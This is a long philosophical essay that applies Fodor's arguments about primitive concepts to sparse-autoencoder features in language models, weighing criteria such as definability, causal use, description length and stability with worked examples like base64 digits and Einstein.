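| AND, OR, NOT, IF AND ONLY IF | 8 | 88% |
| AND, OR, NOT | 130 | 87% |
| NAND | 519 | 84% |
| NOR | 563 | 85% |
| No connectives | 15,374 | 54% |

Two systems that restricted how AND, OR and NOT could combine came 36 and 47 points behind the best. When the researchers repeated the analysis, the order of the top four systems changed, so the data could not distinguish between them. The best system did not differ significantly from plain AND, OR and NOT, but it was significantly better than NAND or NOR. The study is good evidence against the smallest sets of primitives, at least for this task, but it does not identify a single correct set.

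The full set of 108 concepts included some that refer to other objects, such as "the same shape as a blue object". For these, the researchers tested sixteen combinations of additional primitives. The best one added "there exists", "for all" and "at most one", and explained 66 per cent of the variance. Adding primitives for generalising over properties such as colours made every combination's predictions worse. The researchers conclude only that people do not readily use such thoughts to learn a rule from examples. People may still be able to think them, just as they can understand NAND.

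The systems with the best scores contain more primitives than necessary. IF AND ONLY IF can be defined with AND, OR and NOT. If people still treat it as a single step, a concept can have a definition and be primitive in someone's mind. Fodor argued that most concepts are primitive because attempts to define them fail, but a successful definition would not have shown that a concept was complex.

The participants were presumably adults, and Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge that people may have constructed some of the primitives earlier in life. Someone born with only NAND might have learned AND, OR and NOT as a child and used each as a single step ever since. Her learning curves could look the same as those of someone born with all three.

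### A universal mind with a limited memory

In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi argue that such shortcuts are an important way of learning concepts. Their argument starts from Turing-universal systems, which can carry out every possible computation given enough time and memory. Some are very simple, such as Rule 110, which consists of a row of black and white squares and eight rules for updating them. Rule and Piantadosi think that human minds are universal too, partly because people can use such systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can in theory already express every concept, and nothing could add to its expressive power. They therefore agree with Fodor that learning doesn't add any, but deny that this makes learning concepts impossible.

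However, universality concerns what a system can compute from its inputs, so it does not by itself guarantee that a mind can represent everything. The learner who can tell only whether a card is green and whether it is triangular could not pick out the striped cards, even if her mind were universal.

A real mind also has limited memory, so it can gain expressive power in practice by naming combinations of its primitives. Suppose a learner's only primitive connective is NAND, and she can think of formulas with at most three connectives. She can express AND and OR, which take three NANDs each, but not "exactly one of p and q", which takes five. If she stores AND and OR under their own names, which is called chunking, she can express it as (p OR q) AND (p NAND q), with only three connectives. Rule and Piantadosi note that in research on programs that build libraries of such named terms, "primitive"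 often means any term with a name, even one the program constructed from simpler terms.

Fodor could reply that naming a formula does not remove its parts, and that his argument was about minds with unlimited resources. This reply works if the learner still computes the NANDs whenever she uses AND. But she might come to perform AND as a single operation, without using NAND. By Pylyshyn's standard, AND would then be one of her basic operations, and the correct list of her primitives would depend on when we examined her.

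Georges Rey's distinction between possessed and manifest concepts suggests another objection, that the learner possessed the longer concept all along. Rule and Piantadosi agree with Carey that this notion of possession is empty, and propose instead that possession comes in degrees. If specifying a concept takes T bits of information and the learner must get R of them from outside, she possesses it to the degree T − R.

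They illustrate this with word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which takes about 587,000 bits to specify. With only a keyboard, the user has to supply nearly all of this information. Other programs have unlabelled buttons that each insert a piece of the text, and these buttons are like named chunks. With a button for each of the 19 chapters, the user only has to supply their order, which takes log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. With a button for each of the roughly 4,850 sentences, the order takes about 52,400 bits, so the program supplies about 91 per cent of the information. The paper gives 36,316 bits and 94 per cent, apparently because it used natural logarithms in this case.

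The measure still depends on the choice of primitives, because T depends on the language used to describe the concept. A theorem limits the difference in T between two universal languages to a constant, however complex the concept is. But for a concept as small as AND, that constant could be larger than the whole description, so the measure cannot determine whether AND or NAND is simpler.

### Parts in a description and parts in a mind

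Rule and Piantadosi also argue that concepts have parts even if those parts are not concepts, just as a text file is made of bits rather than smaller files. Combinatory logic can express every computation with two operations, S and K. So if DACHSHUND is a computation, it can be described with S and K, or with the black and white squares of the cellular automaton Rule 110. There are infinitely many such systems, and what is primitive in one is a compound in another. Rule and Piantadosi conclude that every concept can be described as having internal structure, and that concepts very likely do have it. This would undermine Fodor's 1981 premise that most word-sized concepts have no structure.

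But describing a thing in terms of certain parts does not show that it has them. We can describe a calculator's multiplication circuit as adding repeatedly, even if it multiplies another way. If a description were enough, S would have parts too, since we could define it in another system, and nothing would be primitive. To show that DACHSHUND has parts in someone's mind, we would need evidence that the mind uses those parts.

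Rule and Piantadosi also argue that DOG and CAT must differ internally, or the mind could not tell them apart. That seems right, but the difference need not consist of meaningful parts. In ASCII, a standard code for text, the letter A is 1000001 and B is 1000010. The codes differ, but neither letter contains a simpler letter. Fodor's primitive concepts could likewise differ physically without having other concepts as parts.

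Rule and Piantadosi suggest that a learner could test hypotheses made of simpler computations that are not themselves concepts. They do not claim that we can define concepts in terms of other concepts, but their suggestion challenges Fodor's premise that a learner can state a hypothesis only in concepts she already has. If minds work this way, a child could learn DOG even if it has no other concepts as parts, and she might be born with a few simple operations instead of tens of thousands of concepts. The existence of systems like combinatory logic does not show that minds do work this way, and Rule and Piantadosi regard what the mind's basic operations are as an open empirical question.

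## What would make a representation primitive?

Which representations are primitive depends on which ways of combining representations count. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* describes Siskind's 1996 model of word learning, in which a child starts with concepts such as CAUSE, GO and UP. She can build LIFT from these, because x lifts y when x causes y to go up. This works only because one concept can fill a slot in another. If she could combine concepts only with AND, OR and NOT, she could form CAUSE AND GO AND UP, but this wouldn't specify which thing does the causing and which goes up. She could then have LIFT only as a primitive.

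In Georges Rey's version of Fodor's argument, which Carey sets out, the rule for forming compounds from primitives is "logical construction". A sparse autoencoder's rule is addition. Almost every direction is a weighted sum of other directions, so defining a compound as a latent whose direction is such a sum would make almost every latent a compound.

### Why weighted sums leave nothing primitive

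Leask and colleagues studied a layer of GPT-2 Small that has 768 dimensions, and the dictionary they decomposed has 49,152 directions. At most 768 of these directions can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Given any 768 independent directions from the dictionary, we can build the other 48,384 as weighted sums. We could equally start from a different independent set of 768 and build the first set.

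In a plane, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), so it looks like a compound. But (1, 0) is also about 1.67 × (0.6, 0.8) − 1.33 × (0, 1). Each of the three directions is a weighted sum of the other two, just as we can define each of GREEN, TRIANGULAR and MATCHING from the other two.

We might allow only positive weights, since latent values cannot be negative. Then (0.6, 0.8) is still a compound of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 0) is no longer a compound of (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). This restriction no longer separates compounds from primitives if the dictionary also contains opposite directions, as some dictionaries for Gemma 2 do. On a compass, north-east is a positive sum of north and east, but east is also a positive sum of north-east and south.

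Limiting the number of terms in the sum would not show which directions are primitive. An exact sum of four directions from the dictionary would be informative, because a random direction in 768 dimensions is very unlikely to equal such a sum. But we can rearrange a short equation as easily as a long one. If the direction for Einstein were the sum of those for scientists and Germany, the direction for Germany would be Einstein minus scientists, so the equation gives no reason to treat Einstein as the compound and Germany as the part.

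A criterion therefore has to pick out some combinations and give a reason for ignoring the rest. There are at least six candidate criteria, and two latents are good tests of them. One is the latent for digits inside base64 strings, which could be a compound of BASE64 and DIGIT, or a unit that the general base64 latent merely summarised. The other is the latent for Einstein, whose direction was roughly a sum of six meta-latents, including those for scientists and Germany.

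### Parts that are present whenever the whole is

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that mental representations have constituents, just as the written sentence "Ann loves Bob" contains the word "Ann". On their view, the part is present whenever the whole is, and mental processes can respond to it directly. A representation would then be primitive if it had no such constituents. They thought constituents explained why anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann. They also argued that neural networks either lack constituents or are just one way of building a system that has them.

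Paul Smolensky replied that vectors can have constituents too. In his scheme, the network multiplies the vector for each thing by a vector for its role and adds the products. The simplest version gives each role its own pair of numbers. If Ann is (1, 0) and Bob is (0, 1), then with the lover's pair first, "Ann loves Bob" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Bob loves Ann" is (0, 1, 1, 0). Adding the vectors for Ann and Bob without their roles would give (1, 1) for both thoughts.

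Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the parts of such a sum need not be present when the whole is, unlike the words in a written sentence. For example, the vector (1, 0, 0, 1) is the sum of (1, 0, 0, 0), for Ann as lover, and (0, 0, 0, 1), for Bob as loved. The same vector is also the sum of (½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, −½, −½, ½), which stand for nothing in particular. However, if a later layer processed the first two numbers separately from the last two, it would treat Ann and Bob as parts. Whether a vector has constituents may therefore depend on what the network does with it next.

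Both sides of the dispute also assume that concepts are mental objects. On the abilities view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from other things and draw inferences about them. If so, there might be no mental object that could have constituents.

In the base64 example, the criterion rules out DIGIT as a constituent of the general latent, which also fires on letters. BASE64 could be a constituent of the digit latent, because that latent fires only on tokens in base64 strings. But this doesn't show that it is one, since a property can accompany a representation without being part of it. Every dog is an animal, for example, but Fodor denied that DOG has ANIMAL as a part.

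The Einstein latent always adds the same direction, so if that direction has a German component, the component is present whenever the latent fires. But two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.04, so the Einstein direction will have a small component along almost any other direction. Researchers therefore have to decide how large a component must be to count as a part.

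### Representations without definitions

Fodor's evidence that most one-word concepts are primitive was that nobody could define them. By this test, the digit latent is complex, because it fires on a token that is a digit and belongs to a base64 string. But the general latent is complex too if it fires exactly when at least one of the narrower base64 latents does, so the test doesn't show whether the general latent or the narrower ones are primitive.

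The representation of Einstein counts as primitive so far, because the six meta-latents describe him only loosely and don't define him. But a representation without a definition could still have another kind of structure, such as the prototypes that Fodor argued against.

A description can also help someone acquire a concept without becoming part of it. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* discusses a proposal by Weiskopf (2008), in which a person who can think of something only as THE THING I HAD FOR LUNCH introduces a new symbol, SANDWICH. She can then think about sandwiches she never ate, so having been her lunch is not part of the new concept. Similarly, training may have placed GPT-2's direction for Einstein close to its directions for Germany and for scientists because the model should make similar predictions for all three, even if no later layer uses the Germany and scientist directions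 as parts of the Einstein direction.

### Units that later layers use

What later layers do with a representation seems a better guide, because it is a fact about the network rather than about our ability to define things. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that someone might make about a feature, roughly in order of strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the activation than without it |
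| Accessibility | A specified kind of decoder recovers the feature's value to within a stated error |
| Identification | A method recovers the feature's own direction |
| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to |

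The stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. For instance, a later layer could use a feature without recovering its exact value. Accessibility also depends on the decoder. Suppose two features share one dimension, so that the activation is 1 if only the first is present and −1 if only the second is. If each is present independently on 1 per cent of tokens, a ReLU decoder recovers 99 per cent of the variance in each, while the best linear decoder recovers only 50 per cent. A researcher using a linear probe could wrongly conclude that the network hardly represents either feature.

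Dictionaries can also have many latents for a direction the network barely uses. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2024) in which changing one high-variance direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary dictionary had 593 latents for that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output had two. Using later computation as the standard can therefore remove a lot of splitting.

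There is some evidence that the network causally uses the digit latent, since the latent makes further digits less likely. The decomposition of the Einstein latent comes entirely from the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't support any claim about what the network uses.

### Swapping one concept for another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) has some of the clearest evidence that a language model can use a representation as a unit. The researchers, who mostly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a given word, now or later. To find them they calculated

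J = E[∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)]

which measures how a small change to the activation h at token t affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. They averaged this over a thousand texts. Multiplying J by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions are linearly dependent, like those in the GPT-2 dictionary, and an activation has no unique decomposition into them. The researchers therefore allowed only positive sums of a few directions, usually no more than 25, and called the points they could reach this way the J-space. They describe the limit on the number of directions as somewhat arbitrary.

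They next computed a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation after "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The closest positive sum of 16 word directions typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. They also asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it, and while it did so they swapped its chosen item for another. Swapping only the J-space components put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainders, which hold over nine tenths of the variance, did so in 5 per cent. The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so the size of the changes does not explain the difference.

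A second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the word directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such questions, the researchers also located the middle step without using word directions. Swapping its J-space component changed the answer to match the new concept on 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent when they swapped the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space values at their original levels, the rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through the J-space as well.

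The same swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. For example, replacing France with China should change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. When the swap works, several later computations respond as if they all used the same representation.

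Later layers also tend to settle on one concept at a time. When the researchers fed the model mixtures of two country names, the activation in the early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it stayed close to the activation for one country and then switched sharply to the other. This suggests that the later layers represent the countries more as separate items than as points on a curve.

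### Why use as a unit does not show that a representation is atomic

A swap exchanges everything the representation contains. Suppose the direction for France is the sum of two parts, one that the model uses to answer questions about capitals and one that it uses for questions about languages. Swapping it for the direction for China would replace both parts and change both answers. The result would be the same if the direction for France had no parts.

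To test whether a representation has parts, researchers would have to swap only some of them, such as the German component of the Einstein vector. If GPT-2's predictions about Einstein's nationality changed but its predictions about physics did not, that would be good evidence that the vector is a compound. Finding no such effect would be weaker evidence that it is an atom, because the researchers might have divided the vector in the wrong place.

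The word directions can't settle whether a representation is primitive, because they depend on the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" has no token of its own, so it shows up as "prompt" and "injection" even if the model represents it with a single direction. Finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together also doesn't show how the model relates them. Similarly, adding the representations of Ann and Bob loses the information about which role each person has.

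What counts as a unit may also depend on the task. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer about a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage after the same swap, the model still wrote in Spanish. The direction worked as a unit for answering questions about the language but not for writing in it, so a criterion based on use has to specify which later computations matter.

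### The shortest description and the most stable list

We could instead call a representation primitive if it belongs to the shortest adequate description of the network's activity. In the code that Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed, with 25,000 latents and 7 bits for each value, each active latent takes about 21.6 bits. If the six components could rebuild the Einstein direction perfectly, a dedicated latent would save five active latents, or about 108 bits, each time it was used. If we also count the 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits needed to specify the new direction, the latent would shorten the total description after about 50 uses. A latent for base64 digits that replaced separate latents for BASE64 and DIGIT would need about 250 uses, because it would save only one active latent each time.

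On these assumptions, the shortest description includes both compounds if the text is long and neither if it is short. The researcher could therefore change which representations count as primitive by collecting more text, without changing the network. Shortening the description is a good reason to give a compound its own name, but that name is still an abbreviation for the compound's parts, however often people use it.

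Stability sounds like a more objective criterion. It requires a real unit to reappear when the dictionary size, random seed or collection of text changes. The general base64 latent seems to fail this test, because larger dictionaries replaced it with a growing number of narrower ones. It might return in a much larger dictionary, as the general latent for the letter "a" did in the study by Peng and colleagues. The decomposition of Einstein came from a single dictionary, so it provides no evidence about stability.

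Some methods that split a network's weights, rather than its activations, give more stable counts. Shi and colleagues describe one by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), who divided about 28 million weights of a small language model into simple components. The number of components the network used stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers halved, doubled or quadrupled the number available. In comparable methods based on activations, the number of working latents grew with the dictionary. Bushnaq's method requires the network to keep working when any combination of the components marked as unimportant for an input is removed. This discourages splitting, because a component that is too narrow can distort the output when it is left in for an input where it does not belong.

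This is some of the best evidence that a count can reflect the network rather than the size of the researcher's list. But the trained decomposition did not fully meet its own requirement, because the researchers could still find removals that changed the output drastically. Each component also has the simplest form a piece of a weight matrix can have, so a more complicated mechanism would appear as several components that someone would have to group.

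Stability also doesn't show that a representation has no parts. Water has the same composition in every sample, but it is still a compound. A latent for Einstein could appear in every training run because the network often combines the same properties, and a latent for BASE64 AND DIGIT would still be a conjunction even if it were stable.

### Primitive at one level, or within one explanation

A representation might also be primitive at one level of explanation but not at another. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* notes that people sometimes call a concept primitive if it is one of the basic terms of psychology, even if neuroscience could analyse it further. A person could then partly acquire a primitive concept, even though it has no other concepts as parts. Experience might produce some of the lower-level conditions for having it, such as particular connections between neurons.

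Fodor's later view has a similar structure. In 2008 he suggested that people first learn a stereotype, such as what dogs typically look like, and that a process in the brain then produces the concept. He accepted that the first stage was learning but thought the second was just something that brain tissue does, with no psychological explanation.

A lower level usually explains how the level above it works, as transistors explain how a NAND circuit works. A larger dictionary only describes the same activations with more directions, so dictionary size alone is a weak reason to call the general base64 latent primitive at a coarse level and the digit latent primitive at a finer one. The narrow base64 latents also do not form a single finer level, because their categories overlap. Without an independent reason to recognise a level, we could call any dictionary a level and its latents primitive.

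In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) explicitly define atomic units relative to an explanation. They study attribution, which means identifying what contributed to a model's output. They call a unit atomic if we assign it a contribution directly, without dividing it further within "the chosen explanatory interface". They argue that input words are poor units for attribution. In the syllogism about Socrates, the word "Socrates" is a name, the subject of a premise and a step in an argument, so crediting the word doesn't show which of these roles mattered.

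Ideally, each unit would correspond to one concept and each concept to one unit. They derive five requirements:

- No two units duplicate each other.
- The units cover all the concepts.
- No unit mixes unrelated concepts.
- No unit goes unused.
- Few units are active on any one input, so that a person can follow the explanation.

The first four depend on which concepts we want to explain and how finely we divide them. If we want to explain only when a model recognises base64, three latents for base64 duplicate one another. If we also want to distinguish letters, digits and encoded text, a single base64 latent mixes three concepts. The latent for Einstein is a good unit for explaining which person a model represents, but a poor one for explaining which nationality it represents. Zhang and Wang refer to an ideal number of concepts for a layer, but that number is defined only after someone chooses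 the level of detail.

Zhang and Wang also tested hundreds of autoencoders and weighted each latent by its share of total activity. The ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8 per cent of total activity, and in some dictionaries for more than 30 per cent. Latents with larger shares tended to be less interpretable and to duplicate others more. For GPT-2 Small, sparser dictionaries had more concentrated activity in 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. They therefore ask whether greater sparsity divides features into smaller units or mainly concentrates activity in a few latents.

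Defining units by an explanation's purpose is sensible for someone who needs an explanation, and it states the choice openly. But whether a unit is atomic then depends on the explanation rather than the network. The researchers also say that their requirements are not sufficient for causal use, because whether later layers use a unit depends on the context and the outcome in question.

### Requirements that conflict

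The candidates disagree about the two test cases:

| A representation is primitive if it … | Digits in base64 | Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| has no parts that are always present | May be a compound | Depends on how large a component counts as a part |
| has no definition | Complex | Primitive so far |
| works as a unit in later computation | Affects predictions, but its parts need a separate test | Needs an intervention |
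| belongs to the shortest description | Primitive if the text is long enough | Primitive if the text is long enough |
| is stable across dictionaries | Doubtful | Needs further training runs |
| is basic at one level or for one purpose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

The disagreements suggest that a satisfactory criterion would have to specify which combinations count and explain why the representation of Germany can be part of the representation of Einstein but not the reverse. It would also have to distinguish a representation's parts from properties that merely accompany it, as being an animal accompanies being a dog. The result should depend on the network, not on the researcher's choice of dictionary size, text or vocabulary, and it should be possible to show by experiment that a result is wrong.

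The attractive features of the six candidates are not all compatible. The learner who began with only NAND now performs AND as a single step, so AND is primitive by the standard of how she now computes but complex by the standard of what she built it from. The Einstein latent raises the same problem, since its direction may be a sum of others even if every later layer uses it as a single unit. A criterion could use both standards only if it distinguished two senses of "primitive".

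Seeking the shortest description also conflicts with stability across texts, because the shortest description gives frequent combinations their own names, and frequencies vary between texts. Requiring that the network use each primitive as a unit conflicts with having a single list of primitives, since the representation of Spanish was a unit for one task and not for another. An explanation that people can follow needs few active units, which favours compounds like "blue square" over the simpler colours and shapes.

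The most promising combination is probably to test for parts by their use. We could call a representation primitive, relative to a stated set of later computations, if it cannot be divided so that those computations respond to the pieces separately. This would distinguish the parts of the Einstein representation from arbitrary pieces of the vector, because exchanging the German part would have its own predictable effect. It would also make the answer depend on what the network does. Researchers could show that a representation is a compound by finding one division that works, but even a long search that found none would not show that it is primitive, because there are infinitely many ways to divide a vector.

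## Does Fodor's argument have a determinate target in a network?

If nothing determines which of a network's representations are primitive, Fodor's claim that a learner cannot acquire primitives may have nothing definite to apply to. We can state this challenge as a short argument:

1. The nativist claim is that a system cannot learn its primitive representations.
2. A neural network has no unique set of primitive representations.
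3. Therefore the nativist claim is neither true nor false of neural networks.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole, though its second premise and the main nativist replies have published defenders. Nobody seems to have defended the verdicts on Fodor's three versions in print, so their only support is the reasoning given for them.

Feature splitting is the obvious evidence for the second premise, but it is compatible with three views. A network might have a definite list of primitives that autoencoders recover badly, it might have no such list, or it might have a different list for each level of detail and each way of combining representations.

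### Definite features and a poor instrument

Peng and colleagues make the best case that the facts about a network's features are definite. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features out of a total of M, that the features' directions do not overlap too much, and that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. They then prove that no rival dictionary of the same general kind, however large, can describe every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A rival with fewer than M latents would sometimes need at least 2K of them at once. Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size, but this one also compares dictionaries of different sizes, which is where feature splitting appears.

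The theorem guarantees a unique list only for features that combine much more freely than the colours and shapes do in this example. It requires every pair of features to occur together, including red with green, and none of the shapes has two colours. The coloured shapes therefore don't contradict the theorem, even though they can be described either by nine latents with one active at a time or by six latents with two active.

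Nested features are harder. Let a be the direction for dogs and b the direction for labradors, with values p and c. For any positive number λ,

pa + cb = (p + λc)a + c(b − λa)

Both sides describe the same activation with the same two latents active. The right-hand side removes part of the dog direction from the labrador latent and compensates by increasing the value of the dog latent. Peng and colleagues point out that each latent fires at the same times in both descriptions. But the labrador latent contains a different amount of the dog direction in each, and Fodor's 1981 argument depends on a very similar question, whether LABRADOR has DOG as a part. So even if Peng and colleagues' theory is right, the activations may determine which features there are without determining which ones contain others.

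### Doubts about the list itself

Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, doubts that there is a complete list of simple concepts to find. In a 2024 post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but questions the strong hypothesis that such directions, each with its own meaning, are enough to describe everything a network computes. Smith asks whether DOG is a simple concept or a compound of the breeds, and whether DOG and GREYHOUND could both be simple. Smith sees no reason to assume that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. A longer list may not help. Smith compares it to the number system of a character in a Jorge Luis Borges story, who gives every number its own name, such as "Olimar" or "Gas". These names are precise but don't show how numbers are built from digits.

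Smith also borrows the idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because a search through many continuations favoured it. The program as a whole then treats the move as better, but perhaps no part of it represents the reasons. A network could similarly follow the rule for moving a knight without any component representing the rule. Knowledge of this kind involves no representation to classify as primitive or complex.

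However, a network's explicit representations may still have definite parts even if it holds other knowledge tacitly. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith added that the hypothesis is easier to defend if it claims only that a network computes with definite directions, whether or not people can interpret them, but remains sceptical of that version too.

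Curved representations are better evidence that a network has no fixed set of primitive representations, because many sets of directions can cover a curve equally well. If nothing the network does favours one set, the choice between them is indeterminate, but only for curved representations.

### A different list for each purpose

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) defend the view that the answer depends on the level of detail. They argue that researchers regard feature splitting as a problem largely because they assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists do not assume this about organisms. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when they study a brain circuit, and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels when they study the cell. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should judge a decomposition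 by how well it helps us understand, predict and change a network for a given purpose.

The comparison with biology does not fit feature splitting very well, because a larger dictionary's latents do not explain how a smaller dictionary's latents work. But Williams and colleagues also allow for models that cut across one another, and the overlapping base64 latents fit that description better.

If what counts as a primitive in a network depends on the purpose and the ways of combining representations, the nativist claim is incomplete, but it can be true or false once someone specifies both. Asking whether the network can learn its primitives without specifying these would be like asking whether a town is far away without saying from where.

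On any of these views, a larger dictionary could replace a broad latent with narrower ones, so the second premise does not follow from splitting. To support it, researchers would have to show that several divisions remain equally good even after tests of how later layers use the representations.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because a claim about a list can have the same truth value whichever list we choose. Suppose that two of GREEN, TRIANGULAR and MATCHING are a learner's primitives, but there is no fact about which two. Then none of the three is definitely primitive, but it is definitely true that most of the three are primitive, because every choice makes two of them primitive.

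The nativist claim that a network has its primitives from the start may be false whichever trained dictionary we treat as the list of those primitives. A network usually starts with random weights, and autoencoders find far less stable or interpretable structure in networks with random or scrambled weights than in trained ones. So few of the items in any such dictionary seem to have been in the network before training.

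A nativist could reply that training triggered the primitives without the network learning them, much as Fodor thought an experience could trigger a concept. But the dispute would then be about what counts as learning, and choosing a different dictionary would not settle it.

### Expressive power without a list

The 1975 claim that learning cannot increase a system's expressive power does not require one of several interdefinable sets of primitives to be the real one. But rival dictionaries are not always interdefinable. The dictionaries with six and nine latents reconstruct every coloured shape equally well, but only the six-latent dictionary can express blue on its own. Each of the nine directions contains one part colour and one part shape, so any weighted sum of them contains equal parts colour and shape. Peng and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who always sees a tree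 beside a sidewalk invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, she would also need a word such as "nosidewalk".

We should therefore define a network's expressive power by what it can compute, rather than by what a dictionary can express. For example, a single unit with two inputs, one for green and one for triangular, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. By changing the weights and the threshold, training can make the unit fire for 14 of the 16 concepts we can build from GREEN and TRIANGULAR. It can never make the unit fire for MATCHING, or for the opposite concept, which covers cards that are green or triangular but not both. This limit is definite, and we can state it without naming the unit's primitives. We do need to know how the unit combines its inputs, but we can get that from its design.

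Larger networks also have a fixed range. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* points out that a network's structure determines in advance which settings of the weights are possible, and learning only selects among them. The 1975 claim has a definite truth value whether expressive power means this whole range or only what the network can represent with its current weights. Under the first meaning, the claim is true of any network whose structure stays the same, but it is close to trivial because, as Carey replied to Rey, it treats everything a system could ever come to represent as something it can represent already. Under the second, the claim is false, because training can make the unit separate green cards from others when it previously fired for every card.

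### The structure of single concepts

The 1981 claim is the most vulnerable, because it depends on whether each lexical concept has parts. Laurence and Margolis quote Fodor's statement from that year that "what Empiricists and Nativists disagree about is the structure of lexical concepts". If there is no fact about that structure, the two sides have nothing to disagree about. Laurence and Margolis note that moderate nativism depends on the same question, so it would have the same problem, as would much of the research that Fodor's argument inspired. Beth Levin and Steven Pinker, for instance, justified studying the structure of word meanings partly as a way to discover the innate material from which people build concepts.

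The claim that most lexical concepts are primitive could still hold if it were true on every acceptable list, as with GREEN, TRIANGULAR and MATCHING, though claims about which particular concepts are primitive might not. There is presumably a fact about whether a person had CARBURETTOR at birth. But if there is no fact about whether CARBURETTOR is primitive, its being primitive cannot be the reason it is innate.

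In networks, even the general claim depends on what counts as a compound. If every weighted sum is a compound, at most 768 of the 49,152 latents in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary (less than 2 per cent) can be primitive, whichever directions are chosen as the starting set. If a representation is primitive whenever it has its own latent, all 49,152 are primitive. Anyone applying Fodor's 1981 argument to GPT-2 would first have to defend a rule for how primitives combine into compounds.

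### Complex concepts as well

Fodor's 2008 argument does not depend on dividing concepts into primitive and complex, because its conclusion is that people can learn neither kind. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* traces the argument to a concession Fodor made in 1981. He suggested that a complex concept might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and that the learner could use it in reasoning, memory and perception only after confirming it. Learning could then make a concept available for general use. By the same reasoning, a concept that is already available for general use cannot be learned, and in 2008 Fodor argued that this applies to every concept.

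Suppose a network already represents BASE64 and DIGIT separately, and a later layer can respond to the two together. Fodor's reasoning implies that the network already has BASE64 AND DIGIT, whether or not a dictionary contains a separate latent for it, so feature splitting is largely irrelevant to this version of the argument. The 2008 argument does require that there be a fact about which concepts a network has at a given time, and a standard for when two representations express the same concept. Researchers can gather evidence about both by changing the activations and observing what the network does.

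Another problem with applying the argument to networks is that it assumes a learner states hypotheses in concepts it already has. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. We can describe each possible setting of the weights as a hypothesis, as *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* does, but the network does not have to represent that hypothesis to move towards it, so it doesn't need the concept in advance. This objection would apply to human learning only if people learn in a similar way.

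### Counting only what every dictionary includes

A nativist who accepts that there are several good dictionaries could still call a representation primitive only if every admissible dictionary treats it as primitive, and complex only if every admissible dictionary treats it as complex. Some philosophers handle vague words this way, calling a man definitely bald if he is bald on every reasonable way of drawing the line. Nobody seems to have proposed this for sparse autoencoders, but some experiments bear on whether it would work.

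Peng and colleagues found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. They also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from datasets that use Wikipedia and one from datasets that do not. Between any two collections, 26 to 59 per cent of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15 per cent matched, and typically about 1 per cent. Dictionaries trained on different texts therefore have a good deal in common.

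But the common part shrinks as we add conditions. A direction that persists across sizes may not persist across collections of text or training runs. Under the fallback, the many latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of their nine runs would be neither primitive nor complex.

The common part is also biased towards frequent features. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary recovers a feature if the feature is frequent enough compared with the total frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. If the nth most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/n², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows with the square root of the dictionary's size, so quadrupling the dictionary only about doubles that number. Their simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, but still recovered the frequent ones first.

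Peng and colleagues compare these features to the concepts for which almost every language has a word, such as RIVER, RED and FIVE. But a universal concept need not be primitive. It can have a word in every language because people everywhere need it, even if it has parts or people have to learn it. On Carey's account, for example, children have to construct exact number concepts like FIVE.

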